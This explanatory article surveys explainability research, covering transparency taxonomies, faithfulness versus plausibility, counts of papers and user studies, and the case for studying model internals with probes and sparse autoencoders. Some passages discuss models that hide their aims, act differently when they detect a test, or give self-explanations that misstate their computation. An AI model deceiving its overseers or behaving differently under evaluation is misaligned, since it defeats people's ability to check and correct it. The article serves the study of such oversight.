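# Explaining AI models from the inside or for their users: why explainability research leans towards model internals

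## What it means to explain a model, and to whom

Explainability research develops and tests ways for people to understand why a machine-learning model produces its outputs. The field is also called interpretability or explainable AI (XAI). Its hardest cases are models such as neural networks, which turn an input into an output through millions of interdependent numbers. These numbers are set by training rather than chosen by a programmer, and a person can read them all and still not know why the model produced a particular output.

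Suppose a bank uses such a model to score loan applications and refuses one because of its score. The applicant wants to know whether the bank treated her fairly and what she could change before she applies again. The loan officer, who must sign the refusal or override it, needs to know whether to trust this score. The developer wants to know whether the model works as intended. A regulator cares less about one applicant than about whether the bank's decisions as a whole comply with equality law. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter, 2019) similarly separates the questions of system builders from those of people subject to a decision. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) also uses a rejected loan, to distinguish local from global explanation. A local explanation gives the reasons for one decision, which is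 mostly what the applicant and the officer need. A global explanation describes the patterns a model follows in general, which someone looking for bias needs to know.

### Transparency and post-hoc explanation

Much of the field's vocabulary goes back to *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, in which Lipton (2016) complained that papers used "interpretability" as if it had a technical meaning when it had none. He divided it into transparency, which concerns how a model works, and post-hoc interpretability, which covers what else people can learn from a model once it exists, often without learning how it works.

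Transparency comes in three forms. A model is simulatable if a person can take the input and the model's parameters and, in reasonable time, work through every calculation that produces the output. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning, as when one node of a decision tree separates patients with high blood pressure from the rest. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. For a linear model, which adds up weighted inputs, one can prove that training will settle on a single solution. Lipton saw no such guarantee for deep neural networks.

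Whether people can interpret a model depends on its size and inputs as well as its type. Lipton notes that the American credit-scoring company FICO trained its models by logistic regression and cited interpretability as a reason. Logistic regression multiplies each input (the applicant's debt ratio, say, or her number of late payments) by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. A loan officer could check the score on paper if the model had ten inputs, but nobody could if it had ten thousand. Lipton therefore denies that linear models, rule lists or decision trees are interpretable by nature, because a deep enough tree may be less transparent than a compact neural network. Even a readable weight can mislead, because it depends on which other inputs the developer included. For example, the association between vaccination and flu risk can be positive or negative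 depending on whether the model also has inputs for old age and infancy.

The three properties are still in use. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) sorts its candidate models by these properties and limits the depth of its decision trees to keep them simulatable, but it still calls interpretability an ill-defined concept.

Post-hoc explanations include written reasons, pictures of what a network has learned, accounts of what one output depended on, and comparisons with similar cases. For example, the bank could show the officer past applicants whom the model treats as similar to this one. Lipton points out that people are interpretable only post hoc, since the process by which they decide may differ from the process by which they give reasons. Post-hoc explanation appeals to developers because they can keep an accurate but opaque model in service and add the explanation afterwards.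 Mittelstadt and colleagues draw the same distinction between transparency, which addresses how a model functions, and post-hoc interpretation, which addresses how it behaved and why.

### When, with what access, and for whom

Lipton warned that his division was not absolute, and it becomes less clear-cut when people use it to contrast research on a model's internals with research for its users. That contrast treats three things as one: when the explanation is produced, which parts of the model the method can access, and who receives the explanation. These vary independently, as five common methods show.

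A decision tree is a branching series of yes-or-no tests. LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) fits a simple linear model to the original model's outputs around one input and reports the linear model's weights. A gradient saliency map highlights the parts of an input, often regions of an image, where a change would most affect the output. An activation is the list of numbers a network computes at one layer for one piece of input. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few items from a large learned dictionary. A self-explanation is a language model's own written account of why it gave an output.

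| Method | When the explanation arises | What the method needs | Who usually receives it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shallow decision tree | With the model; the decision rule is the explanation | The rule itself | Anyone able to follow the branches |
| LIME | After training | Inputs and outputs only | Developers, and sometimes users |
| Gradient saliency map | After training | Gradients, which depend on the weights | Developers, and sometimes users |
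| Sparse autoencoder | After training | Activations | Researchers |
| Self-explanation | After training, with or after the output | A prompt | The user who asked |

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to identify which internal parts of a trained network produce a behaviour, and how. Its methods, including sparse autoencoders, work on models that are already trained, so in timing they are as post hoc as LIME. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) recount in *Mechanistic?* that Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish the tracing of circuits, groups of connected components inside a network, from saliency methods. Both come after training, so his distinction was not about timing.

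There is still a case for separating mechanistic interpretability from other post-hoc methods. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that a trained network's computations already contain an implicit explanation of its outputs. The researcher extracts that explanation, whereas LIME builds a new, simpler model alongside the original. *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* (2024) describes the difference in statistical terms. A typical post-hoc method applies the same summary to every model, whereas mechanistic interpretability starts with one model and searches for a summary that reveals something about it. Once the summary is chosen, though, both face the same doubts, including whether it relates to any concept a person would recognise. These are good reasons to treat mechanistic interpretability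 as a distinct kind of post-hoc method, but it is still post-hoc because it is applied after training.

Saliency maps are confusing in a different way, because computing the gradient requires access to the weights but the result is a shaded picture of the input that contains nothing about layers or activations. Lipton classifies both these maps and LIME as local post-hoc explanations. In *Stakeholders in Explainable AI*, Preece, Harborne and colleagues (2018) instead call methods that draw on a network's inner states transparency-based, and reserve "purely post-hoc" for methods such as LIME that do not. Their example of a saliency map shows a congested road, but they made it with LIME, and they explain in a footnote that it doesn't meet their own definition. Someone who sees only the picture can't tell which kind of method produced it.

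Self-explanations, in which a model explains its own answer, are hard to classify by how much access to the model they require. The user only needs to be able to prompt the model. The same network produces both the answer and the explanation, but nothing in the procedure ensures that the explanation describes the computation behind the answer.

### Two readings of "focused on internals"

Critics often complain that explainability research has focused on model internals at the expense of the people who need explanations. Whether this is true depends on how broadly "internals" is defined.

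Liao and Varshney (2022), in *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)*, distinguish a narrow scope of explainability, which covers the model's processes or internals, from a broad scope that adds information about training data, performance and uncertainty. They place LIME in the narrow scope, along with SHAP, which uses a rule from game theory to divide credit for an output among the input features, though neither method needs access to the model's internals. Under this classification, nearly every explanation algorithm concerns internals, and the complaint that research leans towards internals means that researchers neglect the other things users ask about, such as what data a bank trained its model on and how often the model is wrong.

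Under the strict reading, research on model internals includes only the study of weights and activations. This excludes LIME, SHAP and counterfactual explanations (small changes to the input that would have changed the output). A saliency map is computed from internals but isn't a study of them, so a strict count should also exclude it, though someone sorting papers by the access each method needs would include it.

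Saphra and Wiegreffe find four meanings for the word "mechanistic". The broad technical meaning covers any research that describes a model's internals, including its activations or weights, while the narrow one requires a claim about causes. Of the two cultural meanings, one covers the output of a particular research community and the other covers all interpretability research in AI. The label is therefore a poor guide for counting papers. For example, probing, which trains a small classifier to read some property off a network's activations, is much older than the mechanistic movement, but *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) observes that researchers now often classify it as mechanistic. A search for the label would miss much of the earlier work.

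Writers on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, distinguish "transparency" from "explainability". Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, use "transparency" for the inspection of a system's inner workings. They use "explainability" for methods that explain how its decisions would have differed in other circumstances, and describe it as after-the-fact transparency. *Large Language Model Alignment* (2023) makes a similar distinction and considers transparency more relevant to alignment. Transparency here is an activity, whereas Lipton used the word for a property of the model. A large language model whose activations researchers inspect is still not transparent in his simulatable or decomposable sense.

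### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation can satisfy the person who receives it and still be wrong about the model. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) therefore argue for separating plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process that led to the model's output.

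Suppose a bank's lending model relies on postcodes, and applicants from the low-scoring postcodes also tend to have high debts. If a rejected applicant is told that her debts were the reason, the explanation will sound sensible to her. She may then spend a year paying them off and be refused again.

An explanation that helps people make better decisions is not necessarily faithful to what the model computed. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with an imagined system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People would find the highlighted words more convincing, so they would accept the model's output more often when it was correct and make better decisions. Yet the highlights would have no connection with anything the model had computed. People also cannot judge faithfulness by inspecting an explanation, because anyone who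 understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation.

Researchers therefore test explanations on the model itself. They erase the words that an explanation marks as important and check whether the output changes, or measure how often a simple stand-in model reproduces the original's outputs. Jacovi and Goldberg want the same tests for models that supposedly need no separate explanation. Some researchers had treated attention, a component that weights the parts of an input against one another, as inherently interpretable, until later experiments cast doubt on its faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg also ask researchers to grade faithfulness by degree instead of giving a yes-or-no verdict. Any explanation simpler than the model loses information, so a determined critic will always find an input on which the explanation and the model disagree.

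Agreement in outputs is weaker than agreement in method. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation behaviourally faithful when it produces the same outputs as the model. To have explanatory faithfulness, it must also predict intermediate values at each layer that closely match the model's actual activations over a given range of inputs. A rule about debts could reproduce every decision in the bank's records and fail this second test completely. The bank could also catch the error from outside, by rescoring the same application with lower debts and an unchanged postcode, but that works because somebody already suspects the postcode. When a model has hundreds of inputs and nobody suspects a particular one, checks from outside can miss a lot.

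The gap between plausibility and faithfulness is widest for self-explanations, because language models are good at producing convincing text. According to *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024), most evaluations of self-explanations had measured plausibility, and researchers had no agreed measure of faithfulness. Critch and Krueger warn that if developers optimise explanations to convince people, they are in effect training the system to deceive those people whenever it has made a mistake.

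### Three levels of evaluation

How to test an explanation depends on what it is for, and Doshi-Velez and Kim order the possible tests by how close they are to real use. In application-grounded evaluation, real users do the real task. For the bank, loan officers would decide on real files, some with explanations and some without, and evaluators would count the errors the officers catch. Doshi-Velez and Kim add a demanding baseline, which is how much an explanation written by another person would have helped.

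Human-grounded evaluation still tests explanations on people, but simplifies the task so that volunteers can replace professionals. The experimenter might show volunteers pairs of explanations and ask which is better. In a harder version, volunteers see an input and an explanation and predict the model's output, or they also see the output and say what would have to change to reverse it. Choosing the better explanation measures little beyond plausibility, while prediction at least tests whether the volunteer has learned something about the model.

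Functionally-grounded evaluation, or functional evaluation for short, involves no people and uses a computed proxy for an explanation's quality, such as the number of features it mentions. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider this appropriate mainly after experiments with people have validated the measure, or when a method is still immature or such experiments would be unethical. Later authors have used the term differently. In *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey of explanation methods for language models, it means checking faithfulness, which is how well an explanation reflects the model. A short explanation can score well in the original sense but badly in the survey's, so a paper that reports a good functional result may be using the term in either sense. The survey also found that researchers in its field rarely did application-grounded evaluation, because each test takes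 a long time and fits only one application.

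## What explainability papers study, and why they lean towards internals

Critics who say explainability research neglects users in favour of model internals claim that most papers concern internals and that few researchers test their explanations on people. Several groups have counted papers on one or both points. Their estimates of how often researchers test explanations on people differ by a factor of about thirty.

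### What the papers are about

Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, counted explainability papers from three large machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, in 2023–2024 (their breakdown by conference also includes ICLR 2025). They selected papers whose abstracts contained "explainability", "explainable", "interpretability" or "interpretable". They then had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judge which were mainly about explaining machine-learning models, and kept those 617. For each one, Gemini also answered 20 yes-or-no questions about what the researchers claimed to have done.

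By this count, 31% of the papers were mainly about concept-based explanations, which describe a model's behaviour through concepts a person could name, such as stripes in an image, rather than single pixels or words. This group includes work on sparse autoencoders, since researchers hope that each item in the learned dictionary will match one such concept. Mechanistic interpretability accounted for 19% of the papers. Another 18% were about saliency maps and other feature attribution methods, which score how much each input feature contributed to an output. Fewer than 3% were about data attribution, which traces an output back to particular training examples.

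These groups overlap. A paper that uses a sparse autoencoder to find which parts of a network produce a behaviour is both concept-based and mechanistic. Together, the two groups cover between 31% of the literature, if every mechanistic paper is also concept-based, and 50%, if none are. Moshkovitz and colleagues suspect that many papers belong to both, so the true figure is probably below 50%.

On this evidence, internals are the largest topic at these conferences, but they don't clearly make up most of the research. If "internals" means only the study of weights and activations, even 50% may be too high, because some concept-based work builds named concepts into a new model instead of investigating the inside of an existing one. If the term also includes feature attribution, the upper limit rises to 68%.

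The counting method may also make some user-facing work look rarer than it is. The four search words don't include "explain" or "explanation", so the count misses any paper on counterfactual explanations whose abstract uses none of those four words. None of the 20 questions covers counterfactual or written explanations either, so the ranking lists no share for them. More than a quarter of the 617 papers fit none of the four topics above.

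Gemini's labels are uncertain too. Moshkovitz and colleagues checked 25 randomly chosen labels by answering the questions themselves, and they agreed with Gemini on 22 (88%). With so small a sample, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 96%. The checks were also spread over 20 different questions, so they give almost no information about how well Gemini recognises, say, a mechanistic interpretability paper. Some questions must be easier than others, because Gemini found applications to speech in fewer than 1% of papers, which would be very unlikely if it gave a wrong answer for one paper in eight on every question. "Concept-based" is probably a harder label to apply, because researchers have no agreed definition of a concept.

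The trend is more reliable than the share in any single year, because errors that stay the same from year to year would not create a trend. The mechanistic share rose at all three conferences, from 18% to 23% at NeurIPS and from 8% to 17% at ICML between 2023 and 2024, and from 20% to 30% at ICLR between 2024 and 2025. The concept-based share rose slightly at NeurIPS and ICLR and fell at ICML.

Moshkovitz and colleagues ran the same questions on papers from two neighbouring conferences, CVPR for computer vision and ACL for language processing.

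| Share of explainability papers | NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR | CVPR 2025 | ACL 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mainly concept-based | 31% | 42% | 25% |
| Mainly mechanistic | 19% | 8% | 27% |
| Mainly feature attribution or saliency maps | 18% | 23% | 9% |
| Claim a test of faithfulness | 56% | 62% | 55% |
| Claim a user study | 11% | 19% | 20% |

The columns for CVPR and ACL are rough. They nominally cover 79 and 108 papers, but their percentages fit samples of 26 and 56 papers respectively. For example, the published figure of 19.2% for user studies at CVPR doesn't match any whole number of papers out of 79. A difference of one or two papers would visibly change the CVPR column.

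The lean towards internals is also fairly recent. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 312 papers that introduced an explanation method at twelve computer-science conferences between 2014 and 2020. The most common type of explanation was feature importance, also called feature attribution, and most of the methods explained single predictions. The review's categories don match Gemini's questions, so the two counts can't give a precise measure of the change. Still, explainability papers at these conferences were mainly about which inputs had mattered to one output, which is close to what the rejected loan applicant wants to know.

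### How many papers include a test on people

Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) give the lowest estimate of how many explainability papers test with people, in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*. They worked with a librarian to search Scopus, a database that covers published papers and preprints, and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. A second search narrowed these to the 253 whose titles or abstracts contained terms for testing on people. Three people scored each of these papers, set 16 aside as off topic, and found that 128 of the remaining 237 reported some kind of evaluation with human participants. Since 128 is 0.7% of 18,254, they concluded that fewer than 1% of explainability papers offer evidence from people.

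The second search was probably much too narrow. It looked for "human", "user" or a similar word closely followed by a term such as "experiment", "test", "evaluation", "feedback" or "interview", but the list of terms did not include "study" or "participant". It would therefore miss an abstract that mentions "a user study with 200 participants", which is perhaps the most common way to describe such work. It would also miss studies that the abstract doesn't mention.

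The larger figure of 18,254 is probably too high. The search accepted any title or abstract that contained "XAI" or placed a word such as "transparent" next to "AI" or "machine learning", so it let in papers that only apply an existing method or discuss transparency as a policy. Suh and colleagues excluded reviews and surveys, and calculate that removing off-topic papers at the rate they found among the 253 would leave the result at about 0.7%. But that rate comes from papers with unusual abstracts, and nobody scored the other 18,001.

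Other collections suggest that 128 is an undercount. Pičulin, Petek and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, analysed 607 explainability papers with user studies, almost five times as many. (This paper, which argues for better user studies, is different from the 2026 paper by Moshkovitz and colleagues, whose title also starts with "Position".) Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*, found 97 papers with evaluations on people from just five years. For saliency maps alone, *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024) lists 68 user studies in 52 publications. These collections may overlap, but it seems unlikely that one family of methods would account for 52 publications if the whole field had produced only 128.

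Even so, 607 papers would be only 3.3% of the 18,254. Suh and colleagues anticipated an error of this size, and point out that even if they had undercounted tenfold, only 7% of papers would include a test on people. Their exact figure is unreliable, but a better search could well support their broader conclusion that such tests are rare in the literature as a whole.

Tests on people are more common at the main conferences. Nauta and colleagues found user studies in the main text of 22% of the 312 papers they reviewed, and this share changed little from year to year. In 23% of these studies, the participants were domain experts in a real application, so about 5% of all the papers reached the application-grounded level. A third of the papers offered only anecdotal evidence, usually a few examples that looked reasonable.

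| Who counted | Which papers | How they found tests on people | Share with a test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Suh and colleagues | 18,254 papers and preprints from any venue | Search terms in titles and abstracts, then scoring of 253 papers | 0.7% |
| Moshkovitz and colleagues | 617 papers from three machine-learning conferences | A language model's answer to one question | 11% |
| Nauta and colleagues | 312 papers introducing a method at twelve conferences | Review of each paper's main text | 22% |

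The 22% and 11% figures cover different sets of conferences, so they don't show a decline over time. The twelve conferences in the older review include CVPR and ACL, where the share was still about 20% in 2025, and several on data mining and information retrieval. The newer figure comes only from the three general machine-learning conferences, and at each of these the share hardly changed from year to year. The fairest summary of these counts is that the share at prominent conferences is between one in ten and one in five, and that it depends a good deal on the conference.

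### Why authors seldom run user studies

The shortage of user studies and the popularity of internals need separate explanations, because a researcher can study feature attribution without recruiting any participants. Most proposed causes would help explain only one of the two.

The usual explanation for the shortage is that user studies are expensive and slow. They need participants, payment, often ethical approval, and weeks or months. Moshkovitz and colleagues suggest that machine-learning researchers may avoid them for these reasons, but they call this anecdotal and offer no data. Custom at each conference seems to matter too. A user study takes about as much time and money in vision research as in any other field, yet the share at CVPR and ACL was nearly double that at the machine-learning conferences. The samples are small, but the older review, which covered a similar mix of conferences,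 also supports this conclusion.

Publishing incentives may contribute to that custom. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) recommends a sequence like the one in drug development, in which small successful trials lead to a large one, but argues that computer-science publishing discourages large user studies of existing methods because they propose nothing new. It says this is especially true of studies in which the method fails. This is an opinion based on experience in the field, and it fits the finding that 77% of recent papers at the machine-learning conferences propose a new method. But the user study was the main contribution in 48% of the publications on saliency maps that *How explainable AI affects human performance* covers, so such work does get published somewhere.

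There is better evidence that computed scores have replaced participants. In a common test called incremental deletion, researchers remove input features one at a time, starting with the one the explanation ranks as most important. After each removal, they run the model again and record how much its output has changed. If the bank's explanation ranks debts first, removing the debts should change the applicant's score more than removing a randomly chosen feature would. The researchers average the results over many inputs to get one number for each explanation method.

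A score like this suits a conference where researchers must show that a new method beats the old ones. In about three-quarters of the 617 papers, researchers say they compare a method with existing ones, and they can apply the same score to every method without recruiting participants. Nauta and colleagues found some quantitative evaluation in 58% of the papers they reviewed. That share rose slightly over the years, while the share with user studies stayed level.

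Some researchers also prefer computed scores to user studies on principle, and Nauta and colleagues collect their arguments. User studies are hard to replicate or compare, and many depend on online platforms that pay workers poorly. Small changes to a method's settings can produce thousands of different explanations, far more than people could judge. The most serious objection is that participants favour simple explanations that match their expectations, so they may prefer one that wrongly attributes a rejection to an applicant's debts over one that correctly attributes it to her postcode. Participants who find an explanation strange also can't tell whether the explanation or the model is wrong.

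These are good arguments against asking people which explanation they prefer, but they are weaker against a study that measures whether loan officers catch more of the model's mistakes. Computed scores can also depend on human expectations. Coherence, which means agreement with what people already believe, was one of the two properties measured most often in the papers that Nauta and colleagues reviewed. For example, researchers might compare a saliency map with the part of the image that experts expect to matter. This comparison measures plausibility, even though it involves no participants.

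Another explanation for the shortage is that researchers in human-computer interaction (HCI) do the testing. HCI is the branch of computer science that studies how people use systems, and it has its own conferences. Moshkovitz and colleagues left those conferences out of their count, and they acknowledge that user studies are more common there. Part of the gap they found is therefore a division of labour between two communities, but it is unclear how large a part. Suh and colleagues suggest checking whether papers with human tests cluster at HCI conferences, but leave this for later work.

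Moshkovitz and colleagues think that results pass badly between the communities, so the division of labour may do harm. HCI researchers have long argued that people need some control over a system as well as information about it, for instance a way to correct a decision that an explanation shows to be wrong. Yet most explanation methods from machine learning do not specify what a user could change, or who would have the authority to change it.

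### Developers as the first users

Researchers may also write for developers because developers are the ones who use explanations. Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, interviewed about fifty people at about thirty organisations. Around twenty were data scientists who did not yet use explanation tools. The other thirty or so described how their organisations used explanations of single predictions. The main users there were machine-learning engineers, who wanted to debug a model or check it before release.

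Domain experts, such as loan officers and content moderators, came next. Of the eight uses the study describes in detail, five served engineers and three served domain experts. One of the five was a set of counterfactual explanations for a model concerned with access to Medicare, the American public health insurance scheme. These explanations went to engineers, although a person refused cover would have had an obvious use for them.

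The interviewees gave reasons for keeping explanations away from end users. The explanations often disagreed with domain experts' judgement, in part because the models had picked up coincidental patterns in their data. Some organisations had an expert vet each explanation first. Some kinds of explanation took too long to compute while a user waited. Methods for finding counterfactuals could suggest changes that were impossible in real life. Some explanations also carried a privacy risk, because outsiders might use them to reconstruct information the organisation wanted to protect.

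These interviews are now old and cover a narrow group, because most of the organisations that used explanations belonged to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that develops good practice for the industry. A later survey of 34 researchers and practitioners by Moshkovitz and colleagues partly updates them. In that survey, 62% had intended their explanations for machine-learning specialists, 50% for other experts and 29% for non-experts (they could choose more than one). Specialists were still the most common audience, though by a smaller margin than the earlier interviews might suggest.

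The interviews are good evidence that developers were the main users of explanations, but weaker evidence that this shaped research. The limits of the available methods may instead have determined who used them. If explanations were too slow, unreliable or risky to show to customers, only engineers could use them. Feature importance was by far the most popular technique among the interviewees, often in the form of Shapley values, the credit-sharing rule behind SHAP. None of them reported deploying a method that explained a model as a whole, though some had studied such methods in research. Demand from developers could therefore help to explain the many papers on feature attribution, but it does little to explain why researchers later moved towards sparse autoencoders and circuits.

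Many authors do seem to have developers in mind as their audience. Gemini classified 76% of the 617 papers as claiming to demonstrate a concrete practical effect. This seems to contradict Srinivas's experience of helping to organise a workshop at NeurIPS in 2023. *Explainability Research Must Focus on Foundations rather than Ad hoc Methods* (Srinivas, 2026), written by one of the count's co-authors, describes how the organisers asked for work on practical applications and were surprised by how little they received. The wording of the question put to Gemini probably explains the difference. Its examples of a practical effect were debugging a model, improving its performance and finding spurious correlations, which are all developers' tasks, so a paper could get a "yes" without showing that its method had ever helped a doctor or a loan officer.

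### Why internals in particular

Two further causes bear directly on the choice of topic, and the evidence for both is circumstantial.

One reason papers lean towards internals is that researchers can get access to them. Reading a model's activations requires the model itself, which companies that sell answers over the internet usually don't provide. But when developers publish a model's weights, anyone with enough computing power can run it and record what happens at every layer. Shared software for recording and altering activations removes much of the remaining work. A doctoral student can then complete a study of internals without needing customers or a partner such as a hospital or bank.

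Easier access to published weights would fit the steady rise in mechanistic papers, but many other things changed in the same years, including the models themselves and which research topics were fashionable. Published weights are equally useful for computing saliency maps, a form of feature attribution, yet the share of papers on feature attribution fell at NeurIPS and stayed almost level at the other two conferences. Access makes research on internals possible, but researchers still need a reason to choose it over other work that has become just as easy.

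The other possible cause is that AI laboratories want evidence about a model that does not depend on what the model writes about itself, because a self-explanation can be convincing and wrong. This would best explain the research agenda for language models, which can describe themselves falsely. The small samples from 2025 fit this explanation. Mechanistic papers made up 27% of the explainability papers at ACL, a language conference, and 8% at CVPR, a computer vision conference.

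But the safety worries of a few laboratories can't explain the whole lean towards internals, because they don't account for much of the concept-based work. That topic had its largest share at CVPR, where the models mostly classify or locate things in images and produce no statements about the reasons for their outputs. Computer vision applications appeared in 46% of the 617 papers, and language applications in 26%.

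### A funder that paid for work on users

At least one large funding programme aimed to help users, which is evidence against the idea that explainability research leans towards internals because funders paid only for research on models. DARPA, the research agency of the American Defense Department, planned its XAI programme in 2015 and ran it from 2017 to 2021. The retrospective *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program* (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021) gives the programme's goal as enabling end users to understand, trust and effectively manage AI systems.

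In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, Gunning and Aha write that the programme needed models that were easier to explain, interfaces that presented explanations well, and an understanding of what people require psychologically from an explanation. The slides for prospective contractors (DARPA, 2025) divide the work into two technical areas. Teams in one area were to build a model together with its interface, drawing on HCI research for the interface. The work in the other was to summarise and extend existing psychological theories of explanation and turn them into a computational theory.

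According to the same slides, a user should eventually be able to say why a system acted as it did, why it didn't do something else, when it will succeed or fail, when to trust it, and why it made an error. A person could learn all of this without seeing the system's weights or activations.

The programme also paid for tests on people. Slides from a 2021 event at the US National Academies list 12,700 participants, 1,900 of them supervised. In one project, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, let people give a self-driving car advice as written rules. The slides report that this increased users' trust significantly more than explanations alone did. Trust is a limited measure, because people can trust a system more without getting better at spotting its mistakes, but the project did measure an effect on users rather than study internals for their own sake.

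DARPA's goals and participant numbers show that it paid for some research on users, but not how it divided its money between models, interfaces and psychology, and one agency can't represent all funders. The programme also suggests that a funder can change little by itself. While it was running, the share of papers with a user study at the twelve conferences that Nauta and colleagues reviewed stayed at around a fifth.

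### Research that makes no promise to users

Much research on internals is meant to find out how neural networks work, or to detect dangerous behaviour before a company releases a model, rather than to help end users. A researcher who claims that a group of components performs addition can test the claim by disabling them and checking whether the model can still add. Whether users find the explanation helpful has no bearing on whether the claim is true.

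Moshkovitz and colleagues criticise methods presented as useful to developers, experts or other stakeholders, but they exempt research on internals that mainly aims at a scientific understanding of deep learning. Suh and colleagues also accept that tests on ordinary users are probably unnecessary when researchers use explanations to make scientific discoveries or to study a mechanism, since experts can check the results directly. They believe that such work is a small minority of the field. That may be true of the 18,254 papers in their search, but it is doubtful at the machine-learning conferences, where mechanistic papers alone make up about a fifth of the total.

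A better measure of neglect would be the number of authors who promise to help people but never check whether they have. No existing count isolates that group. The closest figure comes from Suh and colleagues, who examined 237 on-topic papers whose abstracts contained terms for human testing or feedback. They found no evaluation with people in 109 of them, or 46%. In some, the authors argued that their method was explainable by design and so needed no test. In others, they only compared its output with labels that people had written earlier. The search terms make this an unusual sample, so the percentage can't be generalized to the whole field.

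Researchers who study internals sometimes make promises of this kind too. Srinivas recalls that authors often justified their work by its use in critical applications or its effect on users' trust, but seldom demonstrated either. The exemption covers a paper on sparse autoencoders if its authors claim only to have found out how a network stores information, but not if they claim that the method will help doctors judge a diagnosis. Counting papers by topic doesn't separate these two cases, so the share of research on internals cannot by itself show that researchers have neglected users.

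## The case for studying model internals

The main argument for studying internals is that some questions about a model, including several that matter for safety, are hard to settle from its outputs. The argument starts from the fact that training, not a programmer, sets the numbers inside a neural network. Dario Amodei's April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* repeats Chris Olah's saying that such systems are "grown more than they are built". Amodei runs the AI company Anthropic, which he and Olah helped found. He writes that Anthropic will try to make money from interpretability, so he isn't a neutral judge of its importance.

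### What outputs leave open

Two models can reach the same answer in different ways. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, one language model may first identify the state as Texas and then retrieve Austin. Another may have learned a direct link between Dallas and Austin from its training data, so it could fail on a smaller city that seldom appears near the name of its state capital in that data.

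Well-chosen inputs can often distinguish between two such explanations, as with the bank's postcodes, but only if somebody has thought of both. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of methods that few people would have guessed. Image models have recognised elephants by the texture of their hide, and fish by the fingers of the anglers holding them. A small network was trained on modular addition, in which numbers wrap round like the hours on a clock. Researchers worked out only afterwards that it had learned a method based on Fourier transforms, which represent numbers as combinations of waves.

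Asking a model how it reached an answer is unreliable too. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, how it had added 36 and 59. It described carrying the one, the method taught in schools, but inside the network one path had estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit.

Amodei's main worry is deception. If training produced a model that hid its aims, its outputs would be reassuring. He compares testing such a model from outside with asking people whether they are terrorists, which might reveal something but isn't reliable. He adds that because models are opaque, people who worry about deception lack firm evidence, and he sympathises with those who find their arguments unconvincing. Opacity also makes misuse harder to prevent. Developers can find a jailbreak (a prompt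 that gets round a model's refusals) only by trying it, but if they could see inside the model, they might be able to block whole classes of jailbreak at once.

Testers often find ordinary errors by varying the input, so internal evidence is not the only way to settle such questions. It is more plausibly necessary for a model that behaves differently when it detects a test. But internal evidence is hard to check, because nobody has an independent record of what a network is "really" computing. Sharkey and colleagues therefore define understanding by its uses. Researchers understand a network's decisions if they can use their knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal.

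### Probes and sparse autoencoders

Researchers can start from a concept and look for it in the network, or take the network apart and then ask what each piece does. A linear probe does the former. Suppose a developer wants to detect prompts from users who intend harm. She labels a set of prompts as harmful or harmless, runs them through the model and records the activation at one layer for each prompt. Call this activation *h*. The probe is another list of numbers, *w*, of the same length. Multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results gives a score, *h · w*, which a standard formula turns into a probability *p* that the prompt is harmful:

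*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*h · w*))

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, a benchmark for detecting and controlling concepts in language models, train their probes by adjusting *w* to minimise the average of

−[*y* log *p* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*)]

where *y* is 1 if the example contains the concept and 0 if it doesn't. This quantity is small when *p* is close to the correct label. Training the probe leaves the language model unchanged.

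A successful probe shows that the activation contains information about harmful intent, but the model may not use it. The probe may also have learned something that only correlates with the label.

Researchers hoped that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) would find concepts nobody had thought to label, which probes cannot do. They had already tried interpreting individual neurons, but most neurons respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons and so spreads each concept over many neurons.

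An SAE tries to undo this mixing. It converts an activation *x* into a much longer list of numbers, *f*₁ to *f*ₙ, most of them zero. It then uses these numbers to rebuild an approximation of *x*, written *x̂*, from a learned dictionary:

*x̂* = *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *f*ₙ*d*ₙ + *b*

Each *d*ᵢ is a dictionary item, a list of numbers as long as *x*. The matching *f*ᵢ gives the amount of that item to add, and *b* is a fixed offset. Training minimises

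*L* = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ(|*f*₁| + |*f*₂| + … + |*f*ₙ|)

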